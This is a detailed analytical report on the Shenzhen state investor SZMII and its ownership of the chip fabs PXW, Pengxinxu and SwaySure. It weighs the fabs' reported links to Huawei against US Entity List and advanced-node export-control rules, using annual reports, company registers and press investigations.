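# Shenzhen's state investor and the Huawei-linked chip fabs PXW, Pengxinxu and SwaySure

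## The investor, the three fabs and Huawei's need for chips

Shenzhen Major Industry Investment Group (深重投, or SZMII) is an investment company that the Shenzhen city government founded in 2019 and owns. The telecoms company Huawei has its headquarters in Shenzhen, in southern China. Press reports name SZMII as the owner of several young chip manufacturers, including PXW and Pengxinxu, which work on non-memory chips, and SwaySure, which works on memory chips. US officials and trade reporters link all three to Huawei as their presumed customer. The United States restricts what suppliers may ship to Huawei, largely by putting named companies on a list. A new company is not on the list at first, so it matters who owns, directs and initially funded these three.

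### What a fab makes, and why Huawei needs two kinds

A fab, short for fabrication plant, is a factory that makes chips on thin discs of silicon called wafers. Its machines lay down films of material, project a circuit pattern onto them with light, etch away what the pattern leaves exposed, and repeat these steps many times. Another plant usually cuts the finished wafer into individual chips and packages them.

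Few companies now do all of this and also design the chips. According to HKEX's *行業概覽*, the industry overview in a draft Hong Kong listing document, rising costs have pushed chip companies to split the work, so that one firm designs and sells the chips and a contract manufacturer, or foundry, makes them. Huawei's subsidiary HiSilicon designed the company's chips, and TSMC of Taiwan, the world's largest foundry, usually made them.

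Logic chips perform computations, and include the main processors in phones and the processors in the AI accelerators that data centres use to train and run AI models. DRAM is the working memory that a processor reads from and writes to. It stores each bit as a small electric charge in a tiny cell. Making these cells requires a different manufacturing process from making fast logic, so a logic fab can't simply switch to DRAM when memory runs short.

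Huawei sells phones with its own Kirin processors, and AI accelerators under the name Ascend. Both products need processors and memory chips, and the accelerators need an especially demanding kind of memory. *Semiconductors*, an overview by MERICS, a German research institute on China, explains that a modern AI chip combines processors with high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacked DRAM dies. A company without this memory can't ship a competitive accelerator, even if it has plenty of processors.

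Huawei also needs far more than the most advanced chips. TechInsights' *A Tale of Two Foundries (TSMC and HLMC) and One Design House* describes a HiSilicon module that handled Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and satellite positioning in Huawei phones from 2020 to 2023, and notes that the Chinese foundry SMIC had provided HiSilicon with a 28-nanometre process since 2016. (Smaller nanometre figures mean newer processes, and 28 nm is now an old one.) In May 2026 Huawei said it had designed and made 381 chips over six years, according to Fortune's *Huawei touts chip breakthrough to shorten gap with TSMC* (2026). We cannot tell from that count whose factories made them, but a company with hundreds of designs has work for old production lines as well as new ones.

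### How Huawei lost its foreign chip factories

Anyone sending goods covered by US export rules to an organisation on the Entity List needs a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs US export controls, keeps the list. A committee drawn from the departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, and sometimes the Treasury, adds organisations by majority vote and removes them by unanimous vote. According to BIS's *Additions and Revisions to the Entity List* (2022), the committee can add an organisation if there is "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that it has acted against US national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of doing so.

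A supplier can still apply for a licence to supply a listed company, so a listing is not formally a ban. But for many listed companies, including PXW, BIS reviews applications with a presumption of denial, and most suppliers would treat that as a refusal.

BIS put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019. This hurt Huawei because, by MERICS's count, 33 of its 92 core suppliers were based in the United States. But the listing left a large gap. It did not by itself stop TSMC from delivering chips it made in Taiwan to HiSilicon designs, because most of those chips were not American goods.

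In May 2020 the US closed most of that gap with a foreign direct product rule, which extends US export controls to certain goods made abroad with American technology. Nearly every foundry depends on American tools or software. Tom's Hardware's *Blacklisted Huawei and SMIC to Reportedly Build Chip Fab* reported that 99.9% of foundry contracts with Huawei would now need a US licence. That number seems to be rhetorical rather than measured, but the share was very high. *Huawei is hurrying to build a wafer fab* (Clarke, 2020) reported that by August 2020 Huawei's phone and equipment businesses were stalling for lack of chips. Huawei's leading position in smartphones collapsed soon after.

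The obvious replacement was SMIC, the largest foundry in mainland China, but the US also put SMIC on the Entity List in December 2020. MERICS notes that SMIC has since made 7 nm phone and AI chips for Huawei anyway, about five years after TSMC pioneered a process of that class. Supply is still tight. TechNode's *Huawei reportedly building mega facility in Shenzhen* (2025) describes strong demand for Ascend chips but limited production capacity.

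Huawei could also have built its own fabs. Clarke's 2020 article repeated unconfirmed Chinese social-media reports that Huawei was rushing to set up a 45 nm line. But a fab in Huawei's name would need a licence for every American machine it bought, while one in a new company's name would not, at least until BIS either listed that company or found that its chips were too advanced.

### Where the US draws the line on advanced chips

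That second condition is a separate control that depends on the technology in the factory. Suppliers need a licence to send any item subject to US export rules to a fab in China if they know the fab makes "advanced-node" chips. The current thresholds are in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Definitions of Terms*, which is cited here as it stood on 11 August 2026.

A logic chip counts as advanced-node if it meets either of these conditions:

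- its transistors are non-planar, meaning that they rise out of the silicon surface as fins or similar shapes instead of lying flat
- its process belongs to the 16/14 nm generation or a newer one

A DRAM chip counts if it meets any one of three:

- each memory cell covers less than 0.0026 square micrometres, roughly a square 51 nm on a side
- it stores more than 0.20 gigabits per square millimetre
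- it has more than 3,000 through-silicon vias per die (vertical wires that run through the chip and connect it to others in a stack)

A single 16-gigabit die exceeds the density limit of 0.2 gigabits per square millimetre if it is smaller than 80 square millimetres. For a stack, the rule divides the total capacity of the dies by the footprint of one stack. An 8-gigabit die with an area of 100 square millimetres has a density of 0.08 gigabits per square millimetre, well under the limit, but a stack of eight such dies has a density of 0.64, more than three times the limit. A memory maker with fairly ordinary dies can therefore exceed the limit by stacking them, and making the high-bandwidth memory that AI accelerators need requires stacking.

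BIS said in the Federal Register's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) that it controls logic chips because future weapon systems will use them, and memory chips because high-volume data storage requires them.

Because of the thresholds, it matters which process a new fab starts with. The definition covers a 14 nm logic line but not a conventional 28 nm line in the same building, even though many of the machines can be used for both.

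### PXW, Pengxinxu and SwaySure

| Company | English names and abbreviations | Founded | Product | Addresses in Shenzhen on the Entity List |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PXW (鹏芯微) | PXW Semiconductor Manufactory, Pengxinwei, Pengxin Micro, Peng Chip | 2021 | Logic chips to customers' designs, starting at 28 nm | Pinghu, Longgang district |
| Pengxinxu (鹏新旭) | Shenzhen Pengxinxu Technology, Pensun, PST, PXX | Not confirmed | Chips on mature processes, according to trade reporting | Pingshan district; office in Longhua district |
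| SwaySure (昇维旭) | Shenzhen ShengWeixu Technology, SWX | March 2022 | DRAM | Longhua district; a further address in Pinghu, Longgang |

PXW (Pengxinwei) and Pengxinxu (PXX) are different companies, but their names are easy to mix up because the first two syllables sound the same in Chinese. The *xin* in Pengxinwei (芯) means "chip" or "core", while the *xin* in Pengxinxu (新) means "new". In Latin letters, the names differ only in the last syllable.

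The names are even more confusing in English. *Wei* means "micro", so some articles call PXW "Pengxin Micro", which looks like a third company. Pengxinxu also trades in English as Pensun Technology, which is presumably where the abbreviation PST comes from. Articles may therefore refer to Pengxinxu as either PST or PXX, and "Pengxin" on its own could mean PXW or Pengxinxu.

The US entries show that PXW and Pengxinxu are separate companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions and Modifications to the Entity List* (2024) gives them separate entries with no alias or address in common, and lists PXX, PST and Pensun as aliases of Pengxinxu. DIGITIMES Asia's *Huawei's shadow fabs* (2025) also treats Pengxin Micro (PXW), SwaySure and Pensun as three foundries. In the US entries, Pengxinxu and SwaySure share an address, floors 54 to 56 of an office building in Longhua. A shared office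 would be natural for two companies with the same parent, so it is weak evidence that the same people run both.

PXW is the better documented of the two. Light Reading's *Has Huawei found a reliable chip supply channel?* says it was founded in 2021 with Shenzhen's help. Clarke's *Huawei, Shenzhen support creation of local foundry* summarises a Bloomberg investigation, which reported that PXW bought a large plot near Huawei's headquarters for 158 million yuan (about $23 million) in December 2021. According to the investigation, satellite images showed buildings nearing completion, and the company expected to start production at 28 nm in 2025 and then move to 14 nm and 7 nm. Under those plans, its production would start outside the advanced-node definition and later fall within it. PXW described itself as a contract manufacturer of chips for cars, phones and connected devices.

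PXW seems better described as a foundry than as a purchasing company, since a firm that only bought things for others would have little need for a large plot and new factory buildings. Only DIGITIMES Asia, writing about PXW's addition to the Entity List, called it a company that procures chipmaking equipment and materials. The two descriptions may differ less than they seem to, because a fab that has yet to open does little except buy equipment.

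Pengxinxu's founding date is harder to establish, because Entity List entries don't record when a company began. The best clue is a chart of main holdings in Shenzhen Major Industry Investment Group's annual report for 2021 (*2021 年度报告*), which includes PXW but not Pengxinxu. That is consistent with a founding after 2021, but Pengxinxu could also have existed by then and been too small to include, or belonged to someone else.

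DIGITIMES Asia's *Huawei's shadow fab (3)*, from July 2025, describes Pengxinxu as a fab using mature processes, older ones that export controls mostly don't restrict. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) listed it over a significant risk that it would contribute to Huawei's part in China's drive to make advanced-node chips at home. Both can be true, because BIS was judging what Pengxinxu might later do for Huawei. A fab using mature processes can ease Huawei's shortage of ordinary chips, or gain experience before moving to more advanced processes.

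### SwaySure's start and Yukio Sakamoto

SwaySure was founded in March 2022 and had 5 billion yuan (about $745 million) of registered capital, all of it controlled by the city through state-owned assets, according to Chinese state media cited in Wang's *SwaySure Yukio Sakamoto to Break into DRAM Industry* (2022). Registered capital is what shareholders commit to pay in, which may differ from what a company has spent or plans to spend. Table.Media's *Memory chip champion planned* (2022) relayed a claim on Taiwanese websites that city funds would put 300 billion yuan into a SwaySure factory due in early 2024. That is sixty times the registered capital, and the claim deserves little weight without a better source than unnamed websites.

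DRAM is a hard business to enter. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron held 94% of the world market in 2021, according to a market-research figure that Wang cites. A newcomer needs engineers who have run a memory process before, and very few companies employ them.

SwaySure hired Yukio Sakamoto as chief strategy officer in June 2022 or shortly before. He had joined Texas Instruments in Japan in 1970 and was president of the Japanese DRAM maker Elpida Memory from 2002 to 2013. Elpida went bankrupt in 2012, and Micron bought it the next year. At the end of 2019, Sakamoto went to work for Tsinghua Unigroup, a Chinese chip group that wanted to build a DRAM fab in Chongqing. He was to assemble a team of about a hundred people in Japan, but the effort ran into US sanctions and trouble with recruitment.

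Sakamoto died on 15 February 2024, less than two years after his appointment at SwaySure became public. In the obituary *Remembering the late Japanese memory lodestar Yukio Sakamoto*, Howarth does not mention whether Sakamoto still held the post or who took over his work. Howarth writes that Huawei had invested in SwaySure, which conflicts with Deng and Pan's report in *Shenzhen recruits Japanese semiconductor heavyweight* that SZMII owned the whole company. In July 2025 DIGITIMES Asia was still writing about SwaySure's DRAM plans, which it credited to veterans of the Japanese and Taiwanese chip industries.

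## What the investor's own reports and company registers show

PXW's ownership is the best documented of the three fabs, because SZMII described the holding in its own annual report. The evidence for Pengxinxu and SwaySure is company-register data and ownership claims relayed by journalists. SZMII's accounts also raise the harder question of whether it controlled the companies it owned.

### From the city government to PXW

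At the top of the chain is Shenzhen SASAC, the city agency that holds Shenzhen's state-owned companies. It owned 100% of SZMII, according to Shenzhen Major Industry Investment Group's *2022年度报告* (2023), the annual report for 2022. SZMII owned all of Shenchao Technology (深超科技), an investment company whose shares it had received in a free transfer. In its report for 2021, Shenzhen Major Industry Investment Group described PXW as Shenchao's wholly owned subsidiary. The chain at that point was:

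Shenzhen SASAC → SZMII → Shenchao Technology → PXW

The city almost certainly controls SZMII itself. SASAC appoints its chair and directors and picks its auditor. Dai Jun, SZMII's chair, general manager and Communist Party secretary in both reports, had previously worked at SASAC. In 2021 SZMII's registered business included special tasks assigned by the city's party committee and government. It had 65 employees and 15 million yuan of revenue (about $2 million) that year, so it is better described as a channel for public money than as an operating business.

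SZMII described its job as serving national strategy and working on "chokehold" technologies, the Chinese term for those that foreign governments can cut off. In a passage on party work, it set itself the goal of breaking the chokehold of America and the West.

By its own account, SZMII set up PXW in June 2021 and SiCarrier, a maker of chipmaking tools, that August. It planned several production lines for PXW and a capacity of more than 20,000 wafers by 2025, but didn't say whether that was per month or per year. Foundries usually count by the month, as SZMII did elsewhere in the same report when it gave a target of 40,000 wafers a month for an SMIC chip plant in Shenzhen. A monthly figure would give PXW a little over half that plant's capacity, while a yearly one would mean fewer than 2,000 wafers a month, which seems too few for a company planning several lines.

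The 2021 report also contains a supply-chain diagram that includes Huawei's design arm, HiSilicon. The diagram covers "third-generation" semiconductors, a Chinese term for chips made from materials such as silicon carbide, which mostly handle electrical power in things like cars and chargers. SZMII put "HiSilicon and other local design forces" at the design stage and SiCarrier at the stage of making equipment domestically, and did not include PXW. So SZMII expected HiSilicon to have a place in a supply chain that it was paying to build. But the diagram is weak evidence about who would design PXW's chips, because it covers power chips and records no contract or shareholding.

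### Pengxinxu and SwaySure in the registers

Neither annual report mentions Pengxinxu or SwaySure. SZMII's timeline in the 2021 report runs into the first half of 2022 but omits SwaySure's founding that March.

Chinese companies have to register their shareholders, and commercial services such as Tianyancha republish the data. A register entry normally gives the legal shareholders, the capital each has promised and the dates of changes. It doesn't show who chooses customers or approves machine orders, or whether a shareholder has privately agreed to hold its shares for someone else.

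Bloomberg's *China Secretly Transforms Huawei Into Most Powerful Chip War Weapon* (2023) cites Tianyancha data that list SZMII as an investor in about a dozen companies in the chip supply chain. Three of them were fabs linked to Huawei. The article does not name the three or give the size of any stake. They are presumably PXW, Pengxinxu and SwaySure, since later reporters describe exactly these three as SZMII's fabs.

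The ownership percentages come from *Huawei's quiet IDM ambition*, a May 2025 DIGITIMES Asia article by Tsai and Li. They reported that SZMII wholly owned PXW, Pengxinxu (under its newer name, Pensun), SwaySure and a fourth Shenzhen company, Pengjin High-Tech. Much of the article relays South Korean media reports that cited people in the industry, so it is unclear whether anyone in that chain had looked at the company register.

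Two earlier sources, Wang's 2022 article for EqualOcean and Deng and Pan's report, also described SwaySure as wholly owned by the city, so it is fairly likely that this was true when the company started. For Pengxinxu, the only support is the 2025 claim.

Tsai and Li also wrote, citing Bloomberg, that both Huawei and SZMII had invested in the three fabs. But Bloomberg attributed the investments to SZMII alone in its passage on the fabs. Their DIGITIMES sentence therefore shouldn't count as a second source for Howarth's statement that Huawei had put money into SwaySure.

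SwaySure's ownership may have changed since then. *Huawei reportedly backs 12-inch DRAM fab to reduce memory dependence* (Li, 2026) reported in July 2026 that Huawei, SwaySure and the Chinese government were building a memory plant together in Shenzhen. *Leaving Apple, Intel, and Nvidia in the dust?* (2026) called the arrangement a joint venture and noted that Huawei denies the claims. A joint venture could be a new company partly owned by SwaySure, which would leave SwaySure's own shareholders unchanged. It could also mean that Huawei had bought into SwaySure. Without the shareholdings, it is impossible to tell which.

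Pengxinxu's absence from the 2021 chart of main holdings is poor evidence of when it was founded, because the chart also omits SiCarrier, which SZMII had certainly set up by then. eeNews Europe's *Huawei reportedly building secret fab network*, a follow-up to an August 2023 Bloomberg story, described Pengxinxu as a company with plans to build a fab. Pengxinxu probably existed by that summer and could be much older.

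### The fabs disappear while the group grows

SZMII issued its 2022 report in June 2023, after the US had put PXW on the Entity List. PXW, which had half a page to itself in the previous report, is gone. So is SiCarrier. SZMII still named several other chip investments:

- SMIC Shenzhen, which was building a line for chips at 28 nm and older processes
- China Resources Micro, whose new Shenzhen line would make power chips on mature processes
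- Founder Microelectronics, an existing Shenzhen chipmaker that Shenchao had bought outright in 2021
- Zhongtou Tianke (重投天科), a silicon carbide venture
- a leasing company that finances chip projects (芯鑫租赁), in which SZMII held 9.7%

SZMII may have wanted to stop advertising a company under US restrictions, but that doesn't fully fit the pattern. SMIC had been on the Entity List since 2020 and its Shenzhen plant stayed in the report, while SiCarrier was not yet on the list and dropped out. Perhaps SZMII left out only the companies it could still keep quiet about, since SMIC is publicly traded and has to disclose its large investments anyway. The 2022 report is also plainer and has no chart of holdings, so some of the names may have gone when the format changed. Or SZMII may no longer have held the companies.

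Meanwhile, SZMII's balance sheet quadrupled.

| Consolidated balance sheet, billion yuan | End of 2021 (restated) | End of 2022 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total assets | 9.67 | 38.90 | +29.23 |
| Other equity instrument investments | 5.99 | 23.12 | +17.13 |
| Other receivables | 0.003 | 11.78 | +11.77 |
| Other payables | 3.19 | 23.69 | +20.50 |
| Paid-in capital | 4.87 | 13.64 | +8.77 |
| Construction in progress | none | none | none |

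The second and third lines account for 99% of the growth in assets. "Other equity instrument investments" are a type of shareholding discussed below. "Other receivables" are money owed to SZMII outside ordinary sales, which can include advances to companies it has invested in. The city put in 8.77 billion yuan of new capital, and most of the remaining funding came through "other payables", a catch-all for debts that are neither loans nor suppliers' bills. For a company like SZMII, these could well be advances from other public bodies, but it did not name the creditors.

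Some of the extra 29 billion yuan may well have gone to the missing fabs, but some may also have gone to China Resources Micro's line, which was under construction in 2022, or to the national chip fund, which SZMII was still paying into. At least most of the growth was not a reaction to PXW's listing, because SZMII's 2021 report had already forecast total assets of 32 billion yuan for the end of 2022.

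### A sum for 2021

The 2021 report has enough detail for a rough check on how much investment SZMII left unexplained. Its cash-flow statement has 5.61 billion yuan going out on investments that year. Under major investments, it disclosed 1.435 billion for SMIC Shenzhen, 1.5 billion for the leasing company and 45 million for Zhongtou Tianke:

5.61 − (1.435 + 1.500 + 0.045) = 2.63 billion yuan

That is about $410 million, nearly half of the total. PXW was then about six months old and had just bought land, so it may have received some of the money. But the money could also have gone elsewhere. Shenchao had promised 3 billion yuan to the second phase of the national chip fund, which the finance and industry ministries organised, and was paying it in instalments. SZMII didn't say how much of that was paid in 2021. SZMII also had to start SiCarrier, pay an undisclosed price for Founder Microelectronics,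 and finance several smaller funds of its own. The disclosed figures might also be commitments, with the cash paid in a different year.

Any of these could account for a large part of the 2.63 billion, and the chip-fund pledge alone could account for all of it. The sum is therefore only a loose upper limit on what PXW could have received through this line in 2021, not an estimate of what it did receive. It also excludes money that reached PXW by other routes, such as bank loans or equipment leases. The leasing company, for instance, had put 1.5 billion yuan back into Shenzhen chip projects that SZMII did not identify.

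### Whether owning PXW meant controlling it

Accounting rules normally require a company that controls another to consolidate it, which means adding the subsidiary's assets, debts, sales and costs to its own, line by line. A company controls another if it can direct the other's important activities and gains or loses from the results. Owning 100% of the shares nearly always gives a company the power to direct those activities, but an agreement can give that power to someone else.

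Consolidated accounts record spending on an unfinished fab, including building work and machines awaiting installation, as "construction in progress". It moves to fixed assets when the plant is ready for use. Satellite images had shown PXW's buildings nearing completion, so someone had spent a lot on them by the end of 2022. But SZMII reported no construction in progress at the end of 2021 or 2022. Its fixed assets were 257 million yuan at the end of 2022, almost the same as a year earlier and far too little for a modern fab.

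Judging from the accounts, SZMII most likely did not consolidate PXW at the end of 2022, though it never stated this.

SZMII seems to have left Founder Microelectronics out of its consolidated accounts too, despite owning all of it, and a hidden Huawei role isn't needed to explain that. This gives some reason to think that PXW wasn't a special case. Shenchao bought the whole of Founder Microelectronics, already a working manufacturer, in 2021. Yet at the end of that year the entire SZMII group held less than 1 million yuan of inventory, and a chip plant would normally hold more than that in unfinished wafers alone. The group's revenue for the year was the 15 million yuan mentioned above, and its cash-flow statement shows no spending on buying subsidiaries.

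Such holdings might instead be recorded under "other equity instrument investments", a line that grew by 17 billion yuan in 2022. Chinese accounting rules reserve this line for stakes that give the holder neither control nor significant influence, and that the holder does not intend to trade. If PXW's shares were recorded there, SZMII and its auditor were treating a company that Shenchao had founded as a passive investment.

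PXW's land may have been in SZMII's accounts at the end of 2021. PXW bought a plot for 158 million yuan in December 2021, and companies in China usually record purchased land-use rights as intangible assets. SZMII's restated accounts had 286 million yuan of intangible assets at the end of 2021 and less than 1 million a year later. The drop could mean that the plot was no longer in the group's accounts by the end of 2022, but a sale of other land would have had the same effect, and SZMII gave no explanation.

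Other parts of the 2022 report weakly support the same conclusion as the construction line. SZMII reviewed its internal controls that year at its headquarters and three subsidiaries: Shenchao, a fund manager and a biotechnology company. SZMII said these were all its affiliates except those with no actual business. PXW was building a factory, so its absence from the review would be odd if SZMII was running it. The executives' biographies list board seats at SMIC Shenzhen, the leasing company and Zhongtou Tianke, but none at PXW, Pengxinxu, SwaySure or SiCarrier. However, if SZMII had decided not to mention the fabs, it would have left out any board seats there too.

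In a paragraph on supervision, SZMII mentioned that it had carried out a special study of "控股不控权", which means holding a controlling stake without exercising control. The phrase fits fairly well with what the accounts seem to imply about PXW, but SZMII did not connect the study to any company. The study could have been routine, since the phrase is a common complaint among supervisors of Chinese state firms, who worry about state money going into businesses that private partners then run as they like.

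Even if SZMII didn't control PXW, Huawei may not have either. The city could have made the decisions itself and used SZMII to hold the shares. SZMII distinguished between major projects that the government assigned to it and those it chose on commercial grounds, and a new foundry would fit easily into the first group. Shenchao may also have transferred its shares to another owner during 2022, or new investors may have diluted them. It is also possible that the accounts don't reflect who controlled PXW, because accounting rules let some investment companies carry even the holdings they control at fair value instead of consolidating them.

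More detailed documents would probably settle this. SZMII's 2022 balance sheet refers to numbered notes that should break down its 23.12 billion yuan of shareholdings and 23.69 billion of payables, but SZMII left the notes out of the published report. SZMII also obtained an AAA credit rating, and the Shenzhen Stock Exchange approved its plan to sell up to 2 billion yuan of bonds. A Chinese bond prospectus usually lists the issuer's subsidiaries and, if the issuer has left a majority-owned company out of its consolidated accounts, explains why. But SZMII planned to sell these bonds privately, so the prospectus would go to a small group of professional investors. The prospectus, the rating report and any SZMII annual report for 2023 or later do not seem to be readily available to the public.

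## What reporters and analysts found about Huawei's role

SZMII's accounts don't show who ran the fabs. Reporters have investigated this since 2022, mostly through unnamed sources. A few of their findings deserve more weight because they come from records or images that others can check.

### A Huawei executive at PXW

Bloomberg reported in October 2022 that a former Huawei executive ran PXW and that Huawei would probably buy most or all of its output. It also described the building site and PXW's plan to go from 28 nm to 7 nm. Anyone can check the land purchase and the buildings, but the claim about sales is less certain because PXW did not expect to start production until 2025.

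Two months later, Lin's *US adds 36 Chinese entities into Entity List, including YMTC* cited sources who described a senior Huawei executive as the "string-puller" behind PXW's management. Lin did not name the executive or say that they had left Huawei. Their status matters because a current executive answers to Huawei, whereas a new Shenzhen chip company might hire a former one just for their experience.

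Lin's article also called PXW a buyer of equipment and materials. By July 2025, DIGITIMES Asia, which published the article, was calling PXW a wafer foundry.

### The trade association's list

In August 2023 Bloomberg reported a warning from the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), a Washington trade group for American chip companies. According to Business Recorder's *Huawei is building secret network for chips, trade group warns* (2023), the SIA said Huawei had acquired at least two existing plants and was building three more, so that it could get around US sanctions.

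Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Builds Secret Fab Network to Avoid U.S. Sanctions* lists the five. Two were outside Shenzhen, in Fujian province and the city of Qingdao. The other three were:

- PXW, specialising in image sensors and radio chips
- Pengxinxu (under the name PST), with a logic fab capable of 28 and 40 nm
- SwaySure, which was going to make memory for cars, consumer electronics and wearables

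The SIA described a much less ambitious plan for PXW than Bloomberg had the year before. Both accounts could be right, since a new fab can start with image sensors and still plan to make processors later. The chips the SIA described for all three fabs were ordinary ones, not those in Huawei's AI accelerators.

The SIA also estimated that Huawei was receiving about $30 billion in state support. Asia Business Daily's *Huawei, Receiving 40 Trillion KRW in Chinese Government Support* names the central government and the city of Shenzhen as the sources. SZMII's total assets at the end of 2022 were 38.9 billion yuan, or about $5.6 billion, less than a fifth of the SIA's estimate. So if the SIA was right, most of the money must have come through other channels or in later years.

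The SIA's list was influential. In March 2024 US officials were considering sanctions on a group of Chinese chip companies, including SwaySure and Pengxinxu. Most of these companies had already appeared in the SIA's presentation, according to the South China Morning Post's *US said to weigh sanctions against Huawei’s secretive Chinese semiconductor supply network*. Later articles that cite US interest in the companies as confirmation of the SIA's claims may therefore be counting some of the same information twice.

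### Orders to SZMII, and SiCarrier's patents

Bloomberg's December 2023 investigation was the first to treat SZMII as central. People familiar with the matter told its reporters that SZMII had direct orders to support China's chip efforts, and Huawei specifically. They also said the decision to put Huawei in charge of the national effort came from the top of the government. Both claims are harder to check than the register data on SZMII's dozen or so chip investments.

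In its summary of the investigation, the market-research firm TrendForce (2023) wrote that the government set up SZMII soon after the US added Huawei to its Entity List in May 2019, mainly to create a supply chain for the company. That would make Huawei the intended beneficiary, but it would not show who made the decisions.

Huawei's best-documented link is to SiCarrier, the toolmaker that SZMII set up in 2021. China's patent office publishes patent transfers, and Bloomberg found that Huawei had transferred about a dozen patents to SiCarrier. However, the ones Bloomberg described covered soundproofing for electronic machines and designs for data centres, so they don't show that Huawei gave SiCarrier any chipmaking technology.

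The stronger claims about SiCarrier come from unnamed people. They told Bloomberg that it worked mainly with the 2012 Lab, Huawei's internal research arm, and that it hired engineers to work directly on Huawei projects, with instructions not to reveal their real employer. A March 2025 forum post on SemiWiki, a chip-industry site, quotes someone as saying that SiCarrier worked very closely with Huawei's "needs and requests". In 2025 TrendForce described SiCarrier as a spin-off from a Huawei lab. This description and SZMII's statement that it founded the company could both be true, because the staff could have come from Huawei and the capital from the city.

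Yuliangsheng, a SiCarrier spin-off, co-developed a Chinese lithography machine, which projects circuit patterns onto wafers. In September 2026, The Next Web's *China’s answer to ASML runs on Zeiss lenses, Financial Times reports* reported that SMIC was testing the machine and that Huawei was testing it on its own production lines. If so, Huawei now has some chipmaking capacity of its own, in addition to any work it does with the city's fabs.

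### What Huawei denies

Huawei has disputed most of this. It told Bloomberg in 2023 that the government was not supporting it in developing chip technology, and called the claims "entirely speculation and conjecture". It said any suggestion of an in-depth partnership with SiCarrier on chip technologies was "inconsistent with the facts". SZMII, SiCarrier and SiCarrier's affiliates did not respond to Bloomberg's requests for comment.

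In its statement about SiCarrier, Huawei denied only a partnership on chip technologies, so the statement could be true even if Huawei transferred patents on soundproofing. Its later denials seem broader. TecnoAndroid's *Huawei costruisce fabbriche segrete di chip per combattere le sanzioni statunitensi* reports that Huawei denied links to both SiCarrier and SwaySure in 2025, and The Next Web reported that it has denied any affiliation with SiCarrier. If "affiliation" just means shareholding, that denial may well be accurate. But the denials are not much evidence either way, because Huawei would have a strong reason to deny these links even if they were real. Admitting them would invite US restrictions on the other companies.

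### Three plants in Guanlan

In May 2025 the Financial Times published a study of three chip plants in Guanlan, a part of Shenzhen near Huawei's headquarters. The newspaper called Huawei the key player behind all three, according to OODA Loop's *Satellite images reveal Huawei’s advanced chip production line in China*, which reprints the opening of the article. The Financial Times relied on several people familiar with the matter, visits by its reporters near the sites, and satellite images.

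heise online's *Huawei is now apparently also a chip manufacturer* adds that the images came from the satellite company Planet Labs and that construction had been going on since 2022. SiCarrier and SwaySure each operated one of the plants. The third was Huawei's own, and TecnoAndroid reported that it would make 7 nm processors for phones and Ascend accelerators. TecnoAndroid also wrote that the SiCarrier and SwaySure plants were completed in 2024.

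Satellite images are good evidence that large buildings went up quickly, but they can't show who controls the plants. The Financial Times also noted that the three plants have the same distinctive style. The SiCarrier and SwaySure plants may look alike simply because SZMII backed both companies, and a single owner might well use a single design, but that doesn't explain why Huawei's plant matches them. The most likely reason is that someone planned the three sites together, though it could just as easily have been the city as Huawei.

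Accounts of Huawei's role differ. Zuhair wrote in *Huawei Is Reportedly Building a “Mega Chip Facility” In China* that Huawei would not operate the facilities directly but would initially provide money, managers and technical teams. Tsai and Li relayed a claim that the plant attributed to Huawei was probably another SwaySure plant.

The study is mostly about SwaySure and SiCarrier. Zuhair's summary mentions PXW and Pengxinxu only as nearby foundries that are supposedly part of Huawei's supply chain. This is much weaker evidence than the Financial Times had for SwaySure.

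### Eleven fabs and the toolmakers' sales records

In May 2025, Tsai and Li relayed South Korean media reports that Huawei controlled seven companies with 11 fabs, which is the largest claim about Huawei's network. The reports quoted an insider who said that the whole industry regarded these companies as Huawei's, and that even factory employees talked about Huawei running them. This is hearsay, although it would be odd for such talk to be common among the staff if Huawei had nothing to do with the plants.

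The details are less convincing. Tsai and Li counted five fabs for the Qingdao company SiEn and two each for PXW and Pengxinxu, then cited a satellite analysis showing three for SwaySure. That already makes 12, without counting the plant in Fujian. They also reported that at least five of the fabs, including one of SwaySure's, could make chips below 7 nm. SwaySure makes DRAM, and even the leading DRAM makers do not use processes close to that small.

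Some official claims have weak sources too. In October 2024 the leaders of a US congressional committee on competition with China wrote to the Commerce Secretary that former Huawei executives ran SwaySure, and that SwaySure reportedly collaborated with Huawei on research. For these claims, the letter cites two posts from Baidu's discussion and question-and-answer sites (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2024). It cites a better source for the network in general, an October 2023 Bloomberg story about Taiwanese companies helping to build the plants.

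The research firm SemiAnalysis has made the strongest claims about Huawei's role. *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024) treated the companies as a "Huawei Fab Network". A year later, SemiAnalysis wrote in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* that it believed Huawei owned and operated the fabs, and that Huawei had bought more than $9 billion of tools, partly to copy them. Huawei could have operated the fabs, but its owning them would conflict with reports that SZMII held all the shares, unless SZMII held them on Huawei's behalf. SemiAnalysis also relayed reports that the fabs' combined production could exceed SMIC's in 2026, but nothing public suggests that they came close.

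In October 2025, the House Select Committee on the CCP published *Selling the Forges of the Future*, which used sales data that congressional staff obtained from the five companies that make most of the world's chipmaking machines: Applied Materials, ASML, KLA, Lam Research and Tokyo Electron. According to a summary on SemiWiki, SwaySure and Pengxinxu were both among the top 30 customers in China of all five companies between 2022 and 2024. The committee did not accuse any toolmaker of breaking the law.

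SwaySure and Pengxinxu were active companies that were buying from all of these suppliers, and a fab needs machines from several of them. The committee also wrote that Lam may have moved some sales from restricted Chinese companies to newer "substitute entities" that were not yet under restrictions. None of this shows who chose the machines. In March 2024, according to Mobile World Live's *US mulls sanctioning Huawei-linked chipmakers*, the US made a more specific allegation about other companies. It claimed that Huawei had used SiCarrier and Pengjin, another Shenzhen company, as proxies to import restricted equipment.

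### Where the fabs stand in late 2026

| | Reported process | Machines | Confirmed output | Huawei as customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PXW | 28 nm from 2025, then 14 and 7 nm (plan from 2022) | Not clear | None | Expected in 2022 |
| Pengxinxu | 28 and 40 nm logic | Bought from all five big toolmakers, 2022–24 | None | Alleged |
| SwaySure | DRAM, with 28 nm reported for a new plant | Bought from all five big toolmakers, 2022–24 | None | Alleged |

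"None" here means there is no good public evidence of chips leaving the factory, but PXW may well have started its 28 nm line on schedule.

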